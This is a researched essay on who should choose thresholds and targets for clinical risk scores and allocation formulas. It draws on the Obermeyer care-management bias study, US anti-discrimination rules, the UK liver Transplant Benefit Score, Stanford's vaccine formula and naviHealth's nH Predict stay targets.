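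A cut-off set to limit alerts disadvantages the patients it misses. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (Li, Iscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert built to find emergency patients who might join a trial of treatment for opioid addiction. Li and colleagues chose the cut-off to limit the burden of alerts. Three emergency departments would get about 77 alerts a day between them, and nearly nine in ten would be correct. But they estimate that the alert finds only 40% of the patients with the disorder, with a wide margin of error from 24% to 64%. Missing that many patients may be acceptable when recruiting for a trial, but it would be much harder to defend when deciding who gets treatment.

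Too many alerts harm patients as well as annoying staff, which weakens the objection. A review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Escobar, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier automated warning score that made no difference to deaths or intensive-care admissions, and that ward nurses largely ignored. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* found that, in a home-monitoring programme, small increases in the cut-offs could save nurses a lot of time, with limited clinical consequences.

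A nurse who asks for fewer alerts may be protecting herself, her patients or both, and it is hard for anyone else to tell which. If the team has to record how many patients its chosen cut-off will miss, as well as how many alerts it will avoid, someone who does not answer the alerts can more easily judge whether the trade-off is reasonable.

Clinicians can also choose a cut-off that makes work for other people. In the palliative care example, the specialists would benefit from a cut-off of 0.192 if the patients' own teams did the screening. If only the specialists chose the cut-off, they might not see the 49 alerts a month as a burden. *A roadmap* recommends involving a range of stakeholders in discussions of the threshold to balance the effects on users. Kaiser's separate nursing committee served a similar purpose, since it had to consider whether enough nurses would be available to respond.

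This is a good answer for staff, but "users" does not usually include patients. At a cut-off of 0.586, the model in the SickKids example misses 166 of the 205 patients with the condition, and a meeting of the clinical team would include nobody to speak for them. *A roadmap* acknowledges that it does not cover the social and ethical implications of these models, and says they deserve debate among stakeholders, patients and families. A parent who has watched a child deteriorate on a ward might weigh a missed case very differently from a doctor who has answered several false alerts that morning.

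Affected groups may still disagree when all of them are consulted. The specialists might want a cut-off of 0.192, the ward teams 0.586 and the parents something lower than either. It helps if whoever makes the decision can also fund more staff, because the disagreement may be about workload rather than the value of finding a patient. At Kaiser, clinicians worked out what workload they could manage, and executives approved the system and funded the nurses to run it. Ward teams at a hospital without that money would have good reason to insist on fewer alerts.

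## A US care programme: automatic referral for some patients and a doctor's review for others

At SickKids and Kaiser Permanente, clinicians chose cut-offs for scores that predicted what they wanted to prevent. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a score that predicted something else. A large academic hospital in the United States used commercial software to rank patients for a care-management programme, which gives people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. Tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

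### The two thresholds

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, gave the doctors information from the patients' records and insurance claims, and asked them to consider whether each patient would benefit from the programme.

Of every 1,000 patients, 30 qualified automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider another 420. The remaining 550 were below the 55th percentile, the threshold for review, so doctors received no prompt about them, however ill they were.

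Both cut-offs are percentiles, so they fix how many people qualify, not how ill those people must be. If the software ranks one patient too low, another moves up. Even patients in the top group were not guaranteed a place. Only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled, because enrolment also depended on doctors' responses and on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended.

### How the score disadvantaged Black patients

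Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. They set each patient's score, which the software calculated from the previous year's insurance claims, against the illnesses and costs of the following year. They also knew which outcome the maker had trained the software to predict, which outside researchers rarely find out. This let them trace the fault step by step:

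1. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The maker used next year's total medical costs as a stand-in for need.
2. The health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.
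3. The software predicted these lower costs correctly.
4. Black patients therefore ranked below White patients who were no sicker, and had to be more ill to reach the same percentile.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

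To estimate the effect on referrals, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of automatic referrals rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Real software could not be expected to achieve that much, because the simulation used illnesses from the same year that the software was meant to predict. But the swaps raised the Black share at every cut-off above the 50th percentile, so the hospital could not have solved the problem by choosing a different cut-off.

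### What someone approving the cut-off would have seen

Suppose a committee had to approve the 97th-percentile threshold and first ran some sensible checks on the study's data. It would have found the following.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the software use race? | No |
| Do Black and White patients with similar scores cost about the same? | Roughly: $35,541 and $34,059 a year in the top 5% |
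| Do Black patients get a fair share of automatic referrals? | Apparently: 17.7% of referrals, but 11.9% of the sample |
| Are Black and White patients with the same score equally ill? | No: 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions at the cut-off |

The first three results are reassuring. Black patients even seem to do well on the third, but only because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. Only the fourth check reveals the fault, and the committee would think of it only if somebody had asked what the score predicted. A doctor who reads "risk score, 97th percentile" cannot tell that the score predicts high spending.

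The care-programme software ranked patients well by cost, but it should have ranked them by illness. Epic's first sepsis model had a different problem, because it ranked patients poorly. Someone who approves only the cut-off cannot discover either problem. The care-programme software's problem is harder to find because the usual tests of accuracy use the same outcome as the software. If the maker tests a cost model against costs, a good result does not show that the model identifies the sickest patients.

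Involving clinicians in designing the rules may not be enough either. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016) describes a similar programme at Partners HealthCare, a hospital and doctors' network in Massachusetts. A committee of clinical and operational experts helped design its selection rules, which took account of chronic conditions and use of care. But the rules applied only to patients whose predicted medical costs exceeded a minimum, so they never covered sick patients whose predicted costs were low.

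### What the doctors' review corrected

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected very little of the ranking, although they knew their patients and could see information that the score left out. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled with simulated alternatives that took the same number of patients from each band of scores.

| How patients are chosen within each band of scores | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
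|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Actual enrolment, after the doctors' review | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted number of chronic conditions | 26.9% | 6.4% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, the doctors achieved about a tenth of the change that a forecast of illness would have produced. They also chose patients no sicker than a random draw would have.

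The doctors may not have been trying to choose the sickest patients. At Partners, doctors and nurses first judged whether a patient on the list was at high risk, and then whether the programme would suit them. The second decision depended much less on clinical need. Doctors were more likely to refer patients who were older, lived in poorer areas or had not used hospice care. These can be good reasons, because a nurse may be able to do more for someone who struggles to pay for medicines than for someone sicker who already has plenty of support. The low share of chronic conditions therefore doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly.

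Their choices were inconsistent, however. After adjusting for differences between patients, the Partners researchers found that practices referred anywhere from 18% to 96% of their high-risk patients. They excluded more than 40 other practices because these had given the same answer for every patient on their list. Some may have had good reasons, while others may not have taken part properly. A review threshold guarantees that a case reaches a person, but not that the person examines it carefully or uses the same criteria as colleagues.

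Even a very careful doctor would have had trouble spotting the racial bias. Each doctor saw a few dozen patients, one at a time, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of patients with similar scores. Automation bias may have added to the difficulty, but a doctor who distrusted the software would still have lacked that comparison. The review also could not help patients below the 55th percentile.

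### Choosing another target

Cost was a defensible choice. These programmes are partly meant to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and patients with high future costs might gain the most. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

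The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. None of the models used race. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
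| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switched its target from total costs to chronic conditions would nearly double the Black share of the top group and capture only half a percentage point less of avoidable costs. If it wanted to prevent hospital stays, the second model would serve it better than the first in every column except total costs. Total cost is the best target only for a hospital that wants to find its most expensive patients, whether or not it can reduce their costs.

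Data scientists can produce this table, but they cannot decide from it whether the programme's purpose is to save money, prevent emergencies or help the sickest people. The people who run the programme, the clinicians who deliver it and the patients who depend on it should decide that. They must do so before anyone sets the cut-off, because the patients above the 97th percentile differ depending on which score is used.

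Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker after finishing their analysis, and the maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the maker then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used existing data, so it does not show how many more Black patients would have got a place on a programme. The researchers and the maker planned to include improvements in a later version.

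The company was less accommodating in public. A news report archived in the AI Incident Database names the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and quotes it as calling the researchers' conclusion "misleading". According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but using cost to select patients caused the bias. In October 2019, New York's insurance regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the software was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the officials' objection that relying on past spending favoured White patients, who had had better access to care.

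### Illness is not the same as benefit

Even a score that predicted illness perfectly would not rank patients by how much they would benefit from care. Suppose a monitored bed would cut one patient's risk of deteriorating from 40% to 35% and another's from 25% to 10%. Ranking by risk gives the bed to the first patient, which prevents 0.05 deteriorations on average, whereas giving it to the second would prevent 0.15.

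*Beyond Accuracy*, a January 2026 paper by Rifa Ferzana, tests this idea on a larger scale. Ferzana simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, and compared three allocation policies. Each policy used the same risk predictions, with an area under the curve of 0.85. The first gave the slots and beds to patients above a fixed risk threshold until none were left. The second, based on expected utility, gave them to the patients with the greatest expected benefit, calculated as the reduction in risk multiplied by a weight for the severity of the patient's condition. The third allocated them at random. The second policy beat the first by 18–25% and the third by 45–60%.

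A hospital could therefore buy an excellent model, approve a careful cut-off and still give many of its beds to the wrong patients.

The size of the gain is much less certain. The patients are synthetic, and Ferzana chose both the severity weights and the measure of success. That measure is largely what the second policy is designed to maximise, so the second policy was likely to score higher. Ferzana also does not specify the order in which the first policy served patients above the threshold. If it did not start with those at highest risk, simply ranking patients by risk might have closed part of the gap. Ferzana describes the simulation as a conceptual demonstration, not a realistic model of a hospital.

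Someone would need to approve the weights in a real hospital too. In the example of the two patients, if the first patient's deterioration would be four times as serious as the other's, giving the first patient the bed would prevent the equivalent of 0.20 deteriorations, compared with 0.15 for the other patient. This reverses the ranking even though no prediction has changed. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk, because a hospital can never observe what would have happened to a patient who got a bed without one.

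### US anti-discrimination duties since 2024

In 2019 no federal rule dealt specifically with discrimination by such tools. One does now. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and in May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The text, in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online edition of federal regulations, contains three duties:

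- A hospital must not use such a tool to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties have applied since May 2025. HHS cites the Obermeyer study in its Federal Register commentary (2024) and explains that the rule covers tools that rely on thresholds, including paper flowcharts. It gives the example of a kidney function equation that adjusted for race, which meant Black patients needed more advanced kidney failure to qualify for the same care.

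The kidney equation is easy to find under the second duty because race is one of its inputs, but the care-programme software is harder to find because it excluded race. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, argue that audits limited to tools with protected inputs could miss it for that reason. Strictly, a hospital would still have to identify the software, because it used age and sex. But HHS suggests that a hospital may deal with an age input by showing that age is clinically relevant, and a hospital could do that without ever checking whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill.

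The general ban would still apply. HHS expects a hospital that knows or should know of a risk to consult public sources or ask the developer, though it does not require hospitals to find every input that stands in for race. It lists peer-reviewed research as one way a hospital might learn of a risk. A hospital that still allocates care by predicted cost would find it hard to claim it did not know about one of the best-known studies in the field.

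The rule makes a hospital responsible for how it uses a tool, whether or not the developer is also liable. When HHS judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts to identify tools, it may consider the hospital's size, what the developer disclosed, whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools and whether it customised the tool in question. A hospital with 15 or more employees must also name a coordinator for its duties under Section 1557. But the rule on decision tools does not specify who should approve a target or a cut-off, and it need not be the coordinator.

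It also doesn't settle what counts as a fair cut-off. La Cava and colleagues explain that when a condition is more common in one group than another, a hospital generally cannot equalise both the error rates and the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 20% of one group and 50% of another have a condition, and the software catches 80% of the cases in each group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. A flag is then correct 67% of the time in the first group and 89% in the second. If the hospital raises the first group's cut-off to make its flags equally reliable, it misses more of that group's cases. Either result could look like discrimination, so the hospital has to decide which error does more harm and be ready to defend its choice.

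La Cava and colleagues think hospitals should start by reviewing tools that affect outcomes with well-known disparities, whatever inputs the tools use. They also doubt that HHS has allowed enough time for reviews. In its cost estimate, HHS assumes that an organisation can review all its tools in an hour, but experts took ten months to review one kidney equation with two variables.

The duties on decision tools remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions stand, and HHS (2026) described them as "core protections" in announcing it. It is less clear how strictly the department will enforce them. La Cava and colleagues point out that an administration can change its enforcement priorities without changing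 the rule, although courts have allowed patients themselves to sue under Section 1557.

Hospitals may also find it harder to get the information they need. In its 2024 commentary, HHS relied on a separate rule that makes developers of certified health software disclose details of their decision tools to users. MedCity News' *What Is HHS Proposing in Its New Rule?* reports that the department has since proposed dropping transparency requirements for healthcare AI. If HHS drops them, a hospital that wants to know what a score predicts may have to make disclosure a condition of buying the software.

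## Livers in the UK and vaccines at Stanford: formulas approved by committees

The company that made the US care-programme software chose what its score would predict. Committees made that choice for the formula that ranks adults waiting for a liver in the UK and the one that decided who got the first COVID-19 vaccines at Stanford Medicine in California. Both are fixed formulas, not learning systems, but they still bear on who should set thresholds because a committee approving a machine-learning model would also have to decide what the score should measure and whom it might disadvantage.

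### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before that, it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients by need. Under the scheme, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for adults on the national list whenever a liver becomes available from a donor after brain-stem death. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, the formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. The scheme has no fixed cut-off, so the score a patient needs depends on who else is waiting that day.

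NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus the same patient's expected survival without a transplant. The score counts only the next five years, or 1,826 days:

*score* = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Suppose one liver would suit two imaginary patients.

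| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 14 years |
| Full gain | 32 years | 13 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 4 years |

The younger patient would gain 19 more years than the older one, but the older patient gets the liver because the score counts only the first five years.

Real predictions follow the same pattern. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient charities, quotes a modelling study of patients assessed in Edinburgh. The study's two age groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease, but the formula gave them very different scores.

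| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, both groups could expect to live about 4.3 of the next five years, so this half of the calculation hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant.

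NHSBT had meant it to measure more than that. In November 2013 it set up a working unit to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the NHS considered three goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant, and ranking by benefit combines the two. The unit recommended ranking by benefit in November 2014.

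The committee therefore chose the goal openly. The five-year limit also helped decide who would get a liver, but according to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose it because their data didn't cover a longer period.

### Why younger patients wait longer

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients" (quoted by Narayanan and colleagues), but the developers kept it.

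Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days, BBC News reported. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Judging by the Edinburgh modelling, this is a little too strong. Many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach it before they were ill enough to join the list.

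NHSBT's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, replied that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. This is a serious argument, because ranking by lifetime gain would ignore whether a patient can wait. If the 62-year-old in the example gets today's liver and the 30-year-old gets one next year, both live. If the 30-year-old goes first, the 62-year-old may die before another liver arrives.

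But this works only if the younger patient's turn comes. New patients keep joining the list, many of them older and closer to death, and for most patients the score doesn't count time spent waiting. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that younger patients deteriorate on the list, which lowers their chance of a successful operation, and that some die. Waiting also causes harm that a survival score cannot measure. One patient in the charities' statement waited over three years, became too ill to work and described the time as existing, not living.

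Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. Every ranking for a scarce organ, including the present one, favours some groups over others, so this is not a reason to keep the five-year limit.

### The cancer error

Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) that the formula also predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. A longer predicted survival means a lower score, and patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in the first three years, excluding a pause during the pandemic.

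Narayanan and colleagues suggest a likely cause. The formula uses separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer, each based on a different group of people, and the cancer group may have been healthier in other ways. The problem wasn't visible in either model alone and appeared only when someone entered the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without. A committee could easily request this test.

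Defenders of the formula argued in a reply in *The Lancet*, cited in a reader's comment below the article by Narayanan and colleagues, that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify making some of them wait, but it would be a reason for a deliberate rule that doctors could explain to patients.

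NHSBT changed the formula's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after a discussion in its monitoring committee, it also removed whether a patient was in hospital from the formula. In April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the 2022 change had helped patients with cancer as intended.

### Whether the scheme reduced deaths

Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. The fall was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The research team included developers of the scheme.

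The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the period up to September 2025 and gives the share of patients who died waiting or became too ill for a transplant.

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | In each year of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

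Some years under the scheme were much better than before it, and at least one was no better. The pandemic and changes in the number of donors affect these figures. The scheme replaced regional offers with national ones on the same day it introduced the score, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing accounts for part of the improvement.

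The score also controls fewer transplants than its critics and defenders might suggest. Over seven and a half years, about 2,600 of roughly 6,600 transplants from deceased donors went to adults through offers to a named patient. Children and emergency cases have their own priority, and doctors at each centre still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls those livers a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. Local discretion has therefore offset some of the formula's effects, but how much varies by centre.

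### Who decides, and what say patients have

The Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, every transplant centre sends at least one representative to the group's selection and allocation working group, and the centres agree the recommendations. Statisticians may attend as observers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Advisory Groups* lists two patient partners on the Liver Advisory Group itself, Lauren Brown and Jim Kilpatrick. Each organ advisory group also has two lay members.

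Others must approve the advisory group's work. Until 2020 a separate policy committee did this, and it could not meet without non-executive members of NHSBT's board. A clinical audit and risk group now approves the policy. For the recent review of the whole scheme, the British Liver Trust told patients that the medical director and senior managers would make the final decisions.

Patients therefore only advise on the formulas, which clinicians and managers approve. The patients' position has become somewhat stronger. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the advisory groups had changed their rules so that a meeting is valid only if patient partners attend. This means surgeons can no longer settle an allocation rule without patient partners present, although the patient partners cannot outvote them.

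### The review of 2025

The charities first asked the review to have independent experts check the calculation and to have NHSBT explain it publicly. They also wanted the score to account for quality of life on the waiting list and years gained beyond the fifth. In one week, 103 people signed the statement.

The review's draft went a long way towards meeting them. PSC Support's response of September 2025 lists its recommendations:

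- a simpler score that measures need and could include quality of life
- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
- a tool that lets people calculate a priority score
- an appeals process for patients who dispute their priority.

By December 2025 the review committee had finished, and NHSBT had asked Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the changes. Doug Thorburn, who led the review, had co-written the favourable evaluation of the scheme's first two years. But Rowe is one of the doctors who exposed the cancer error, so NHSBT, to its credit, evidently did not exclude its critics.

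No replacement score appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. Earlier changes were also delayed. PSC Support says the draft review found that NHSBT had not made some agreed adjustments after more than five years. The charity wants proper funding for the redesign, including IT systems that can handle changes.

NHSBT can act quickly when the change is simpler. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from doctors and families, who objected that children waited five times longer than adults. The old rule put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Families could easily understand what they were objecting to, whereas a liver patient has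 to work out how 28 inputs combine before making a similar complaint.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine received 5,000 doses of vaccine for a workforce of about 35,000. Its formula allocated seven of them to residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating many of the hospital's COVID-19 patients. Stanford had more than 1,300 of these doctors, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). The figure of seven comes from an open letter by the chief residents, reported in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020), and a resident gave the same figure to the Los Angeles Times. A random draw from the whole workforce would have given doses to about 186 residents and fellows.

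Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that residents were told so few of them were chosen because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation, since they rotate between departments. MIT Technology Review published more of the formula. Points rose with age, and staff over 65 or under 25 got a bonus, so most residents got few points for age. Staff also earned points according to how common infection was in their job and department, but none for the number of COVID-19 patients they treated.

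Some invented numbers show how these rules combine. Suppose each person gets one point per hundred years of age and up to one more for workplace risk. A 60-year-old professor who works from home, but belongs to a department with a risk of 0.5, scores 1.10. A 29-year-old resident with no department listed scores 0.29, even after working a night in intensive care, because the formula counts a blank field as no risk. The Stanford Daily reported similar real outcomes, with some senior doctors who worked from home placed ahead of residents.

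Stanford had formed a committee to create the formula. At a protest on 18 December, a director told residents that ethicists and infectious disease experts had spent weeks on the algorithm and that it clearly hadn't worked right. In its official apology, Stanford took responsibility for errors in the "execution" of its plan and said it had intended the process to be ethical and equitable.

Neither explanation is quite right. The formula worked as designed, but the design wrongly left out contact with patients. Blaming the algorithm also ignores the people who approved the list. According to SorryWatch, a blog about public apologies, administrators had realised by the Tuesday, three days before the protest, that the formula had left out most residents. If that is correct, leaders had time to stop the list and chose to go ahead with it.

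Stanford corrected the formula quickly. By 24 December it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure in clinical work, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

### What committee approval achieved and what it missed

NHSBT's committees gave the liver scheme a stated purpose, a published policy and regular monitoring. These had the advantage of making the scheme easier to criticise, because outsiders could compare its results with its stated aims. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon, also built a web tool that calculates the score. But publishing a rule is of limited use to patients if nobody will explain it. The NHS repeatedly told Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, that she would not understand the calculation. She later used Harrison's tool to discover how her age affected her priority.

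Appeals were a weaker part of the scheme. A doctor can ask a national panel to put an unusual patient on the waiting list, but the panel's approval does not raise the patient's priority. Meredith found that she could not appeal against her score and that her doctors could not override it. The committee had a good reason to limit overrides, since doctors at each of the seven centres would be tempted to favour their own patients. An independent appeals panel would avoid that problem, and the review has now recommended a way to appeal.

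Having suitable experts on Stanford's committee was not enough. Someone could have found the problem within an hour by running the formula on the actual staff list and counting the chosen people by job. A silent trial of the kind SickKids uses would also have revealed it.

NHSBT had tested its formula. Allen and colleagues used a separate group of past patients to simulate who would have received livers under different rules. They designed the simulation to compare deaths and survival across the whole list, and ranking by benefit did well on those measures. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the results already contained clear signs that the score would not work as intended. A test can protect patients only if someone is required to check the results for each group of patients and has the power to delay the launch.

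Later changes also need testing. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed the liver scheme too. The liver change was untested and altered how many patients appeared by name when a liver became available. NHSBT removed it eight days later. No committee had approved it, and a committee that approves only the written policy might not notice a similar change.

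### The case for public participation

People subject to a rule know things about their own situation that its designers may never think to ask about. Patients found the flaw in the five-year limit before the statisticians dealt with it. They did not need to understand survival models to see that a 30-year-old could lose more than five years of life. Stanford's residents would probably have noticed immediately that they had no "location" if someone had shown them the form.

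A further argument concerns legitimacy. Narayanan and colleagues accept that maximising the total years of life saved may be right, but they want a democratic process to decide this, because calculation currently favours whatever is easiest to count. They add that consulting patients about one formula cannot replace a wider public debate about the principle.

Such a debate might not produce the rule that patient groups want. In the survey reported in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, participants cared more about accuracy, impartiality and consistency than about whether they could interpret a decision, whereas the charities' first request was transparency. Participants agreed with the charities that quality of life and years gained should count, but they also wanted to consider past and future alcohol use, which would be much more contentious. Even with an agreed list of factors,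 someone would still have to decide how many days of survival a year of constant pain should be worth.

Participation can also favour those who organise. The charities' statement quotes four patients, who had their transplants at 27, 39, 41 and 46. Their accounts are compelling, but the statement doesn't quote a 65-year-old who would die within months under a different formula and has an equal interest in which one is used. A committee that listens only to the people who write in could replace one bias with another.

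The most practical objection is that participation takes a long time. Narayanan and colleagues cite the public process that redesigned kidney allocation in the United States. It uncovered flaws the developers had missed, but it took ten years, and a far worse system stayed in use meanwhile. A national organ scheme can perhaps justify years of work because one formula covers the whole country. Hospitals have far more thresholds to set and much less time, so a public consultation on each one would be out of date before it finished. An average NHS trust runs about a hundred technologies, and the same sepsis alert may need different cut-offs at different hospitals.

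A hospital could instead ask patients about the values behind its cut-offs. A patient panel might spend a few days considering how much worse it is to miss a deteriorating patient than to move someone needlessly, and its answer could apply to every tool that allocates monitored beds. If the panel decided that a miss was nine times as bad, analysts would start from a 10% threshold and check each model's calibration against it. They could make routine adjustments on their own, but would return to the panel if a bed shortage pushed the working cut-off far above 10% or if one group of patients began to lose out.

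## UnitedHealth's rehabilitation forecasts: alleged limits on how far staff could depart from a prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, uses software called nH Predict to forecast how long patients will stay in nursing homes, and reportedly limited how far its staff could depart from the forecast. Because an insurer pays for the care, it has a financial interest in how long patients stay, whereas NHS Blood and Transplant's committees had no financial interest in which patient received a liver.

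This system belongs to an insurer, but it matters to hospitals because patients who are ready to leave need somewhere to go, and those who leave rehabilitation too early may return to the hospital. The case also shows what can happen when managers with a financial stake control a threshold.

### How the forecast works

Many older patients need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy after a hospital stay. Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money, review each stay as it goes on and stop paying when they decide the patient no longer qualifies.

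Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT describe the nH Predict software in articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million other patients to estimate a length of stay and a discharge date. naviHealth offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and share any savings with their insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

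The forecast has a similar weakness to the US care-programme score, which predicted cost instead of illness, because records of past stays show when patients left but don't show when they were well enough to leave. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the care-programme score, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. If staff keep stays close to the forecast, later records will also make the forecast look accurate.

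### The reported targets

In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast length, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. These figures come from internal documents that STAT obtained, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. One former case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

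The effect of such a target depends on which staff can approve or refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve more days, but only medical directors, who are physicians, may refuse coverage. Coordinators refer a case to a medical director when they cannot tell whether more care is necessary. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and naviHealth has 122 medical directors. Coordinators also use nH Predict to help choose the dates of their reviews.

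The target therefore penalises coordinators for approving more days when they think a forecast is too short. They still take part in the decision but have lost much of their freedom to disagree with the forecast. A review threshold determines which cases reach a person, while this target limits what that person may do next.

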